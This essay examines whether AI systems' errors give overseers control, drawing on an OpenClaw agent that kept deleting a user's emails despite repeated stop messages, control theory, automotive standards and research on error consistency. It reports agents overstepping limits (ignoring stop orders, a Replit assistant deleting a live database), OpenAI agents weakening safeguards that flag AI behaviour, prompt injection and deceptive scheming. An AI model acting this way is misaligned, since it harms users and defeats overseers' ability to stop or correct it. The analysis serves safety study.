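# An AI system's fallibility and human control over it

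## The inference from error to control

The fact that AI systems make mistakes does not imply that people will be able to control them, though a common-sense argument draws that conclusion. Fallibility is a system's tendency to fail at what it is meant to do or is trying to do. Controllability is the property that lets an authorised person or device intervene in how the system runs, with reliable effect (the next section covers how technical standards define it). Control depends on what particular people can see, reach and change, which a system's failure rate does not measure. A flaw helps those people only if they can find it and trigger it on demand before the harm is done.

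### An inbox in February 2026

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. An AI agent takes actions over several steps towards a goal a user has set, and OpenClaw can act through the email accounts and other services its user connects. Yue ran her copy on a Mac mini at home and could send it orders by chat from her phone.

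Yue told the agent to check an inbox "and suggest what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog. It began deleting emails anyway. A screenshot of the chat shows that Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 PM, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running deletion commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later told the agent that she could not get it to stop "until I killed all the processes on the host", in a message that appears in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while IBTimes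 UK wrote of thousands.

Yue attributed the failure to the size of her inbox. The same workflow had run well for weeks on what she called her toy inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the language model inside an agent works from a context window, a limited session memory that holds the chat and all the data the agent has to handle. When the window fills up, the software compresses the older contents and loses detail. Yue's prohibition was in the chat, so the software compressed it too. Enough of the task of clearing out old mail survived for the agent to continue with it. A rule in the agent's permanent memory file would also have survived, and the agent wrote one there afterward.

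Yue might have been able to stop OpenClaw from her phone if she had known the right wording. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a hard-coded command. None of her four messages consisted of that word alone. Within days, a new test version had an expanded set of standalone stop phrases that included "stop openclaw", accepted punctuation after them, and also treated an exact "do not do that" as a stop (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes do not mention Yue, but two of her messages would match the new list.

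Yue was the agent's overseer, the person or organisation responsible for watching a system and correcting or stopping it. She had authority, the recognised right to give the agent orders or stop it. Nobody disputed this, not even the agent, whose later message read "I violated it. You're right to be upset." She also had monitoring, which means observing a system closely enough to learn what it is doing and when it goes wrong, because the commands appeared on her phone as the agent ran them. She lacked access, a working route for an overseer's actions to reach the system, until she got to the Mac mini.

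The agent had a weakness, meaning a condition under which a system reliably performs badly. The condition was an inbox large enough to force compaction while the crucial instruction existed only in the chat.

The agent was fallible throughout, including the good weeks with the toy inbox, when nothing triggered its weakness. It was no more fallible when Yue reached the keyboard than it had been at 6:03 PM, but her route to the machine had changed. Killing the processes would also have stopped an agent that was sorting the mail perfectly, so the mistake didn't help her stop this one. If anything, the weakness reduced her control, because her instruction "don't action until I tell you to" was a means of control and compaction erased it.

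However, the visible mistake prompted Yue to act, and she eventually stopped the agent, so the incident doesn't show that the agent was uncontrollable. It also involved only one inbox. The later section on what overseers need in order to act in time draws on a study of 695 incidents.

### Able and unreliable at once

AI systems in late 2026 are very capable and still make frequent errors, so a mistake like the deleted emails does not show that a system is not yet very capable. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks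 of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that the rise may partly reflect changes in what researchers delegate.

The results also varied widely by task. Between August 1 and October 18, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, so they failed or needed a person's help on more than half. OpenAI's researchers still relied on them heavily. More than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and the median researcher used agent work worth $2,400 a day at list prices. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained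 of "AI slop".

An AI model that can produce research mathematics can still make a sign error. On October 6 OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that a day later the company withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others.

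None of these numbers measures control. With a success rate of 46%, a researcher might cancel a failing run within seconds or might not notice it for a week. Someone running four agents at once probably has more trouble noticing a failing run than cancelling it. EconoTimes also mentions an OpenAI incident report of October 20, according to which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A high failure rate on assigned work doesn't ensure human control, because agents can fail often and still damage the monitoring their overseers rely on.

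### The argument in four steps

Written out in full, the reasoning from error to control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every AI system errs.
2. An error is a weakness.
3. A weakness is something overseers can use.
4. So overseers can control the system.

The safest of these claims is that every AI system makes mistakes, and the rest of the discussion accepts it. Some future system may make so few mistakes that they hardly matter, but the case against the inference from error to control should not depend on such a system.

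Equating an error with a weakness is already doubtful. An agent may get a calculation wrong once and then get it right on every later attempt, without anyone knowing what made the difference. Overseers then have no known way to bring the error about again. Other errors do come from a stable condition, as the lost instruction apparently did. The section on which errors could serve as a means of control covers how many errors are of this kind and how an observer could tell.

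Most of the problem lies in the claim that overseers can use a weakness. The argument requires that these overseers can exploit it with what they know and in the time they have, not just that someone could in principle. Suppose that Yue had understood compaction perfectly at 6:01 PM. She might have forced another round of it by flooding the chat with text, but she could not have chosen what the agent would lose. The first round had removed the prohibition and kept the task, and a second might have done the same.

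A weakness that someone can find and deliberately exploit may also let an attacker take control from the overseer. According to Tom's Hardware, readers warned Yue that an email in her inbox could contain a prompt injection, which is text that an agent takes in as data but obeys as an instruction. An attacker who sent such an email might gain access to all the services linked to the agent.

Even when overseers can use a weakness themselves, they may still not control the system. Making it crash or play badly is sometimes useful, but it is much less than being able to correct the system or stop it reliably when they choose. How much less depends on what controllability requires, so the next section begins with that question. The sections after it test the premises that an error is a weakness and that overseers can use a weakness. Most of the evidence concerns the second premise.

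The claim that overseers can control every system that errs is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, that a system they cannot control never errs. A single system that errs and that overseers cannot control therefore refutes both claims. Ordinary machinery can provide the example, since a lorry whose brakes have failed on a steep hill is malfunctioning and its driver cannot stop it.

In debate, though, the original version reassures people, while the mirror image makes people who worry about losing control look as if they believe the machine is perfect. Anyone who accepts the mirror image will count each AI blunder in the news as evidence against those people's worry.

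### Who argues this way, and two replies

Hardly anyone seems to defend all four steps in print under their own name. The inference appears mainly as an objection that other people answer. Sceptics of AI catastrophe come near it, but it is easy to read more into their arguments than they wrote. *The bullseye framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong that argues against AI doom, predicts that humans "will destroy any AI that comes close" to taking control. The reason it gives for this is that people will not be willing to give up control soon, which does not depend on AI making errors. The post also calls it an open question whether AI could eventually seize control.

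Something close to the reverse appears in The New Atlantis' *AI Can’t Beat Stupid*. The essay objects to stories of AI apocalypse in which raw intelligence "dominates without constraint". It holds that intelligence is only potential power, which someone must painstakingly turn into results in an unforgiving world. This objection concerns how much intelligence can achieve. It doesn't imply that a dangerous AI would have to be flawless, though a reader might draw that conclusion. A person could accept the objection and still believe that a clumsy system might escape its overseers' control.

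The inference appears most plainly in a reader's question, *Won’t we be able to exploit the AI’s critical weakness?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would end in human extinction. Their answer to the question begins "No." They call it "Hollywood logic" to suppose that a superintelligence must have a critical flaw such as a "lack of creativity" or an "inability to understand love". Such a flaw can make a satisfying twist in fiction, but they hold that real AIs show nothing analogous. The page is part of *We’d Lose*, the online supplement to the book's sixth chapter, on why countering or containing a superintelligence would be so hard.

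According to this reply, a superintelligence would have no critical flaw to exploit. If that is right, the inference fails for superintelligence, and there is no need to ask whether people could use such a flaw to control it. But nobody can inspect a superintelligence yet, so the claim rests on argument alone. The reply also considers only the human-looking flaws that films favour, such as trouble with creativity or love. A system without those flaws might still have some obscure defect. Nor does the reply apply to present agents, which have many flaws.

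Another answer is that even if the system has flaws, they don't give overseers control over it. This is a weaker claim, so it is harder to refute. Finding a severe defect in a very strong system would contradict the claim that there would be none. To refute the weaker claim, someone would also have to show that overseers could trigger the defect when they needed to and get the effect they wanted. The weaker claim also applies as readily to an email agent on a Mac mini as to a superintelligence, so people can check it against existing cases. The two answers are compatible, but anyone who relies on the weaker one has to give up the flat "No." Whether a flaw gives overseers control has to be settled flaw by flaw, and sometimes the answer will be yes.

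## What controllability is and why it is separate from reliability

Whether a flaw gives overseers control depends on what control is. Engineers mostly answered that question decades before anyone had to stop an AI agent. They define controllability without reference to how often a system fails. They treat reliability, the opposite of fallibility, as a separate property and measure it differently.

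### The terms of the technical standard

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives the most direct definitions for AI. It is also known as TS 8200, and it defines a failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required". Finding out whether a system has failed requires comparing what it does with what it was supposed to do.

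In the same specification, control means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output and taking corrective action when the two differ. An error therefore creates a need for control, but the means of correcting it must come from elsewhere.

A controller is an "authorized human or another external agent that performs a control". An overseer can be a controller, and so can a device that cuts the power when a machine overheats. The word "authorized" excludes a hacker who has taken over an agent, even if the agent obeys them. The controller must be external because ISO/IEC hold that an AI system does not control itself. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes becomes more reliable, but this gives its overseer no more control over it.

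Controllers act through control points, the parts of a system's interface where someone can apply a control. A control point can be a physical switch, a software function or a component that receives signals. OpenClaw's hard-coded "stop" command was a control point.

ISO/IEC give two conditions for controllability, the property that lets a controller intervene. The system must represent its states to the controller, through internal parameters or observable behaviour, well enough for the controller to control it. It must also accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these must change its state. It makes sense to add that instructions must have this effect reliably, since one that works only occasionally gives little control.

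Neither condition depends on how often the system errs. A translation program that gets every second sentence wrong meets both if it shows its output on a screen and halts whenever the operator presses a key, while a flawless program with no display and no stop key meets neither.

The specification calls the loss of this property an out of control state, in which a system is unsafe and "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". Possible causes include broken communication, defects, a shortage of resources and security problems. Errors can therefore contribute to a loss of control, but a drone that loses its radio link is also out of control even if it flies its route perfectly.

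Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote two definitions of loss of control from AI policy. The code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report describes systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". A system could fit either description whether it does its assigned work well or badly. Barrett and colleagues also point out that control systems that include AI can create risk even when every component behaves exactly as intended.

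### Disturbances and control inputs

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman set out much the same two requirements. To control a machine or process, people must be able to change its inputs, such as the position of a car's steering wheel, and measure its behaviour through its outputs, such as the speedometer reading. The system's state is the smallest set of numbers that someone must know now to predict its later behaviour.

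Kalman called a state controllable if some sequence of inputs brings the system from that state to the desired one, which he set at zero, in a finite time. If this holds for every state, the system is completely controllable. A small example shows how this differs from freedom from error. Take a system with two state variables, which change at every step as follows:

x₁ becomes 1.1·x₁ + noise

x₂ becomes 0.5·x₂ + u

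Both variables should stay at zero, so any other value is an error. The noise is a random disturbance, and u is the control input, a number the overseer picks at each step. Left alone, an error in x₂ halves at each step, and an error in x₁ grows by a tenth.

The overseer's input u reaches only x₂, which engineers write as B = (0, 1). The matrix A describes the system's own behaviour and here has 1.1 and 0.5 on its diagonal. B gives the immediate effect of a unit input, and AB = (0, 0.5) gives what remains of that effect one step later. With two variables, the system is completely controllable only if the matrix [B, AB] has rank 2, meaning that neither B nor AB is a multiple of the other and the overseer can combine two inputs to reach any state. But AB is half of B, so the rank is 1 and no choice of u corrects x₁. An error of 1 in x₁ grows to 1.1¹⁰, about 2.6, in ten steps, even without further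 noise.

Now suppose someone connects the input to both variables, so that B = (1, 1). AB becomes (1.1, 0.5), which is not a multiple of B, so the rank is 2. Starting from an error of 1 in x₁ and none in x₂, the overseer can set u to −2.02 and then to 1.01. The first input takes x₁ to −0.92 and x₂ to −2.02, and the second brings both to zero, apart from any new noise.

The noise is the same in both cases, and only the controllability differs. Noise does not appear in [B, AB], so the test result is the same for a very noisy system and a noiseless one. With B = (0, 1), noise can push x₁ to any value. This proves that x₁ can change, but it does not give anyone a way to choose the change, a difference that the inference from error to control overlooks.

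A system can also be uncontrollable without any noise. Kalman gave the example of two identical processes that share one input. Someone who heats two identical tanks through a single valve can raise or lower both temperatures but cannot affect the difference between them, even when nothing malfunctions.

So far the overseer has been able to see both variables. If the instruments show only x₂, an overseer with B = (1, 1) could correct x₁ but would not know when or by how much. Kalman treated observability as a separate property. A system is observable if measurements of its output over a finite time are enough to work out its state. TS 8200 uses "controllability" to cover both properties, since its requirement that a system represent its states to a controller corresponds roughly to observability, and its requirement about instructions corresponds roughly to Kalman's controllability.

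Testing a system from outside may not reveal a part that the input cannot control. With B = (0, 1), a single pulse sent in while the system is at rest produces a response that halves at every step, so the system looks well behaved. The pulse never affects x₁, the variable that can grow without bound, so x₁ does not show up in the response. Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. A linear system is one whose next state is a weighted sum of its present state and inputs.

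The rank test can overstate or understate danger. If the 1.1 in the example were 0.9, the rank with B = (0, 1) would still be 1, but an error of 1 in x₁ would shrink to about 0.35 in ten steps without intervention. Full rank can make a system look safer than it is, because the test assumes that the overseer can push as hard as necessary. Suppose that B = (1, 1) but u must stay between −1 and 1. Once x₁ exceeds 10, it grows by more than 1 per step without correction, so even the strongest push cannot bring it back. The overseer has to act before the error gets that large.

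### Prediction and influence

Controllability is also separate from predictability, although people sometimes treat a system as uncontrollable because they cannot predict it. In the example with B = (1, 1), the overseer cannot predict the next disturbance but can correct it afterwards. With B = (0, 1) and no noise, the overseer can calculate that an error of 1 in x₁ will grow to about 13,800 after a hundred steps but cannot prevent that growth.

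*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) applies this point to generative models. It argues that engineers made jet engines and chemical plants safe without fully characterising them. The engineers measured a few important quantities while the system ran and used feedback to correct them.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a technique that does the same inside a language model. A simple formula estimates a feature of the text, such as its sentiment, from the numbers that pass between the model's layers. If the estimate leaves a permitted range, the software makes the smallest change to those numbers that brings the estimate back. In Llama-3-8B, this made the text less negative and kept it about as natural as before. The technique did not require anyone to predict the model's sentences or explain how it forms them.

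Amo Alonso and Pavone consider an agent hardest to govern when its overseer can only exchange messages with it, because the overseer can observe its actions and send interventions but cannot directly read or change its internal state.

Such an overseer may have influence without control, meaning that they can change what a system does but can't reliably get the change they chose. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap by asking three small language models for stories with a given formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and continuing each conversation for five turns. When a story missed the target, the user's next message gave the requested and actual scores and said whether the text was too formal or too informal. The models' next attempts changed, but they often overshot the target instead of settling on it.

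The researchers also estimated which formality levels a user could reach from at least 90% of opening prompts. When the request contained no examples, none of the three models covered the whole scale within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

Gemma3-4B had full coverage of formality, meaning it could produce text at every level, but it often missed the level the user had asked for. The same model was almost perfectly accurate when users asked for a text of a given length. Cheng and colleagues stress that such results hold only for the prompts, measurements and starting points tested. Users could not control SmolLM3-3B's formality through these prompts, but the person running the model could still switch it off.

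### How car engineers rate controllability

Car manufacturers have long rated controllability separately from other aspects of risk. Their standard for faults in electronic systems is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Its part on hazard analysis leaves out nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the "timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with outside support. These people can be the driver, passengers or others near the vehicle. For each malfunction in each driving situation, analysts assign a class each to controllability, the severity of the possible harm, and exposure, which is the probability of being in that situation.

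| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
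| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The three classes together determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously the manufacturer must guard against the malfunction. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. When every class is at least 1, the sum of the class numbers determines the level: 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, and 7 means A. If the sum is lower, ordinary quality management is enough.

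The three inputs do not include how often the malfunction occurs. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* contrasts this with IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics whose levels involve only the probability of failure. Under ISO 26262, a manufacturer cannot use a part's frequent failures as grounds for claiming better controllability. The manufacturer has to do more to prevent a malfunction that is harder for the driver to control.

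*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), written for the US road safety agency, applies an earlier edition of the standard to a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. One hazard was that the system would steer too little and let the car drift off the road. In cars that automate both steering and speed but rely on the driver to supervise, the analysts rated this hazard B if the driver was paying attention and D if not. The steering system and its faults were the same in both cases. At the highest severity and exposure, B corresponds to controllability class C1 and D to C3.

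When the hazard was too much steering, the rating was D even with an attentive driver. So the same driver in the same car may be able to correct one malfunction but not another.

Some designs for fully automated cars have no steering wheel or pedals. Becker and colleagues placed all such highly automated cars in class C3, partly because the occupants of a car without these controls could not take over after a failure. That reasoning would apply equally to a car that almost never failed.

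### The four combinations

A system can be reliable, controllable, both or neither. Each cell of this table gives a real system and the means people have to control it.

| | Controllable | Not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | Gemma3-4B, when users ask for a text of a given length | The satellite LAGEOS 1, from the ground |
| **Fallible** | Gemma3-4B, when users ask for a given formality and supply five examples | SmolLM3-3B, when users ask for a given formality in the same way |

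LAGEOS 1, which NASA launched in 1976, is a metal sphere covered in reflectors. Scientists bounce laser pulses off it to measure the Earth. It has no engine or electronics, so very little in it can break, but nobody can send it a command. The people who track it can predict its orbit very accurately but have no way to change it.

Both language models in the bottom row often missed the formality that users asked for. Users could still bring Gemma3-4B to any level on the scale, but not SmolLM3-3B. Knowing only that a model errs on this task is therefore not enough to tell which of the two cells it belongs in.

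A system can also move to a different cell while its own parts stay the same. For example, a lane-centring system that steers too little moves from the controllable column to the uncontrollable one when the driver stops watching the road.

### Reliable parts in the stop route

In practice, controllability depends partly on reliability. A stop button needs a switch, wiring and usually software, and all of these can fail. An overseer has no control if the button doesn't work, so the stop mechanism itself must be reliable.

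Controlling an AI system requires a reliable way for the overseer to stop or correct it, which is separate from how well the system does its task. ISO/IEC make this division explicit by describing a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that implements the AI and one that implements controllability. An agent that fails at half its tasks but stops on command 999 times in 1,000 is easier to control than one that fails at one task in 1,000 but stops on command only half the time.

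Safety engineers count faults in the part that steers the car separately from faults in the driver's controls. Becker and colleagues found 16 ways the control module that calculates the steering could fail, and 37 potential faults behind those failures. For the driver's main controls, such as the button that turns lane centring on and off, they found 3 ways to fail and 20 potential faults.

However, performing the task and stopping the system often depend on the same parts. A second analysis by Becker and colleagues found 1,005 distinct causes of unsafe commands. Of these, 656 could affect the steering commands and 607 could affect how the module switches itself on or off. These figures add up to 1,263, so at least 258 causes could affect both. For example, a power fault or a bad connection might make the car steer wrongly and keep the system from disengaging properly.

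The objection is therefore right that reliability and controllability are linked, but the link doesn't support inferring that a system is controllable because it makes errors. If the errors come from parts that the stop route also needs, more errors mean less control. Errors at the task don't affect the stop route when it relies on separate parts.

Engineers can arrange for a fault to trigger a stop. In one fail-safe design that Becker and colleagues describe, two controllers do the same calculation, and if a fault makes them disagree, the system moves to a safe state. Such a fault helps to stop the system because the designers anticipated it, built a way to detect it and connected the detector to a safe response. If a fault affected both controllers in the same way, they would still agree, and the system would carry on.

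## Which errors could serve as a means of control

An error is a weakness only if it recurs whenever someone recreates the circumstances in which it occurred. An error rate does not show which errors recur this way.

### Two systems with the same error rate

Two systems that process invoices could each have an error rate of 10% but fail in different ways. System A fails on every invoice in a foreign currency, which make up a tenth of its inputs, and on no others. System B fails at random on a tenth of its runs, whatever the invoice. Anyone can make A fail by giving it a foreign-currency invoice. An overseer who wanted B to fail could only run it repeatedly, would need 22 runs for a 90% chance of at least one failure, and could not predict which run would fail.

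Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also point out that an accuracy score does not show whether an AI agent fails predictably on particular tasks or at random. They therefore measure consistency separately. They run each task several times, calculate (2p − 1)² from its success rate p, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which they define to include consistency.

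Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, go further and split a model's error into a systematic part and a random part. They put the same question to a model many times and use a standard formula from statistics:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the model's answers scatter around that average. The paper's main quantity, error-incoherence, is the variance summed over all questions, divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, and a value of 1 means all its error is inconsistent.

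For coding tasks, the researchers count a passed test as 1 and a failed test as 0. Scored this way, system B averages 0.9 on every input, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. Nine runs in ten score 0.1 above the average and one scores 0.9 below it, so the variance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. System A gets the same score every time it runs on a given input, so its variance is 0. Its squared bias is 1 on the foreign invoices and 0 on all others, which averages 0.1.

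| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Squared bias | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.9 |
| Consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues | 1 | 0.64 |
| Error rate after a majority vote of three runs | 10% | 2.8% |

For tasks with only two outcomes, error-incoherence is the probability that a system succeeds when someone picks one of its failures at random and runs the same input again. This probability is zero for system A and 90% for system B. Neither this interpretation nor the two systems come from the paper by Hägele and colleagues, who did not devise the measure to study control.

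Real systems mostly fall between A and B, and an error can be useful without being perfectly systematic. An input that makes a system fail 80% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.2. Trying it three times would produce at least one failure more than 99% of the time.

The last row of the table shows that running each system three times and taking the majority answer removes most of B's error and none of A's. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from the model o4-mini. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and bias did not change. Repetition therefore corrects random errors well, but it does not make them useful to an overseer.

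### An effect that overseers want

A's error gives an overseer control only if its effect is useful to the overseer. A foreign invoice makes A produce a wrong total, but A then goes on to the next invoice. Most errors that people complain about also leave the system running. An agent might reliably invent a citation when asked about an obscure court case, or delete any file with an accent in its name, but neither error stops the agent. To halt a system, an overseer needs an error such as a crash whenever the system reads a malformed date.

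Rabanser and colleagues note that some agents fail when a database returns its columns in a different order. The person who runs the database could easily cause this failure on purpose, but the agent might then either give up or carry on and write values into the wrong columns. Accuracy scores do not distinguish between these outcomes, since a harmless formatting mistake and a deleted file each count as one failure. The researchers also cite an incident in which Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's live database although its instructions forbade this.

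The second requirement is easy to meet in a game. A Go program's opponent wants it to play badly, so the systematic error behind the Go attacks described in a later section automatically had the desired effect. An overseer usually wants something more specific than bad performance.

### How much of the error is random

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. These reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs checked by automatic tests (SWE-bench), and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objectives. The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question.

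The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning across all the tasks and models, when the researchers grouped questions by that length. On the questions with the longest reasoning, variance made up most of the error. The same held for software repairs when the researchers measured length by an agent's actions instead of its words.

Models also reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half, and did the same with the coding tasks. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the longer attempts were much less consistent.

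That comparison still leaves the cause open, as a critic on LessWrong pointed out. A short chain of plausible reasoning may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain can lead to more of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the question is built, whichever model answered it. This is a fair objection to any claim about what long reasoning does to a model. The correlation is enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether a failure will recur, but one who hoped to make an agent's errors more repeatable by shortening its reasoning would need to know the cause.

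On one safety question, about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every sample. The researchers picked this example because it was among the most variable in the set, so it isn't typical. But it shows that a single answer can be a poor guide to what the same model will choose next time, even on a matter that overseers care about.

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Gemma3 models behaved similarly on MMLU, while Llama3 models' errors did not become more incoherent on the hardest questions. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias shrank much faster than variance,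 so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

RobertM, a LessWrong user, argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the paper emphasises these results selectively, because in most of the experiments larger models were equally coherent or more so. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, answered that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and called coherence's relationship with model size "complex" and its relationship with length "extremely robust". On this evidence, overseers can't count on errors becoming either easier or harder to reproduce as models get larger. They do have reason to expect that many failures on long tasks, where an agent has the most time to do damage, won't recur on a second run.

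An overseer who plans to use a weakness also needs to know how reliably one particular input causes failure, which an average over many questions doesn't show. Hägele and colleagues found that 30 samples per question gave stable averages for a whole benchmark but not necessarily for an individual question. Even if an input caused failure in all 30 runs, its true failure rate could still be as low as about 90%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

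### Errors that only look random

Whether an error counts as random depends on what the observer keeps fixed. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers placed one of ten sets of example questions before the real question and took three samples with each set, which gave the 30 samples. If a model always failed after one of these sets and never after the others, it would fail on a tenth of its runs, and its error-incoherence under the pass-or-fail formula would be 0.9, the same as system B's. But anyone who knew about the bad set could make the model fail every time. The measure can therefore overstate how much of the error is beyond anyone's control.

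The failure in Summer Yue's inbox may be another case. It would have looked random to someone who recorded only her request, but someone who also recorded how full the context window was would probably have found the condition.

Another critic on LessWrong argues that the paper's measure mixes at least three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction as its context grows. It may never look for a fact that it needed and could have found with one more step. Or it may have all the relevant information and still choose badly, because training left it with a poor sense of what matters in that situation. The critic proposes a way to tell these apart. If repeating the instruction just before the decision corrects the agent's behavior, the agent had lost track of the instruction. If giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information corrects it, the agent had failed to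 look. Any failure that persists after both changes is of the third kind.

The critic expects lost instructions to account for most of the incoherence on long tasks, but offers no results. If the prediction is right, many errors that now look random occur under a specific condition that overseers could find. The simplest way to search for it is to rerun the failed task, changing one circumstance at a time. Finding the condition would help overseers prevent the error but, as in Yue's case, not steer the agent.

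### Industrial accidents

Based on their results, Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident through unpredictable misbehaviour, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their summary of the paper, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

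The forecast does not hold if developers train a system towards a badly chosen goal, because a better system will pursue that goal more consistently and its error will be mostly bias. The researchers therefore want more work on such goals and on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training scores its behaviour. Errors about what people want can be highly systematic. The section on errors about goals and the off switch covers whether they help overseers.

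RobertM objects that the paper confuses its technical term with the ordinary word. People who hear that an AI is incoherent imagine a muddled agent that gets little done, but error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, however small the total error is. In RobertM's example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, although it hardly errs. RobertM sees no reason to think such a model could not pursue harmful goals. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

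In a first reply, the paper's team accepted part of this criticism. They suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and agreed that some passages overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein later apologised for the hastily written blog post, which the team revised, but defended the paper. On RobertM's example, he replied that having a model whose errors are mostly variance is "a much better position to be in". If such a model did pursue a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time.

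RobertM also complained that the paper rules out deceptive schemers by assumption, meaning systems that hide their real aims until they can act on them. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome. That is true only if the tests include the situations in which the system brings about that outcome. A schemer that answered every test question correctly would have no measured error to divide into bias and variance. The paper acknowledges that its method needs tasks with a known right answer and reveals little about hidden goals.

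The criticism of the name is much less of a problem for the comparison between systems A and B. That comparison depends only on whether a failure recurs, which the measure captures, and not on how clearly either system thinks.

### Whether incoherent systems are easier to control

If advanced systems fail inconsistently, overseers might benefit even without a weakness they can trigger. This idea goes back to a blog post in which Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. The evidence was a small survey of researchers. One group ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and a different group ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, although the judges of coherence often disagreed.

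According to the post, a system that coherently pursues a slightly wrong goal may seem cooperative until its goal and human interests diverge, whereas incoherence "will be obvious at every stage of development" and so should be easier to monitor. Jakub Kraus doubts this in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, asking whether anyone found the incoherence of the image generator DALL-E 2 obvious throughout its development. Kraus adds that a very clever and coherent system could pretend to be less coherent than it is.

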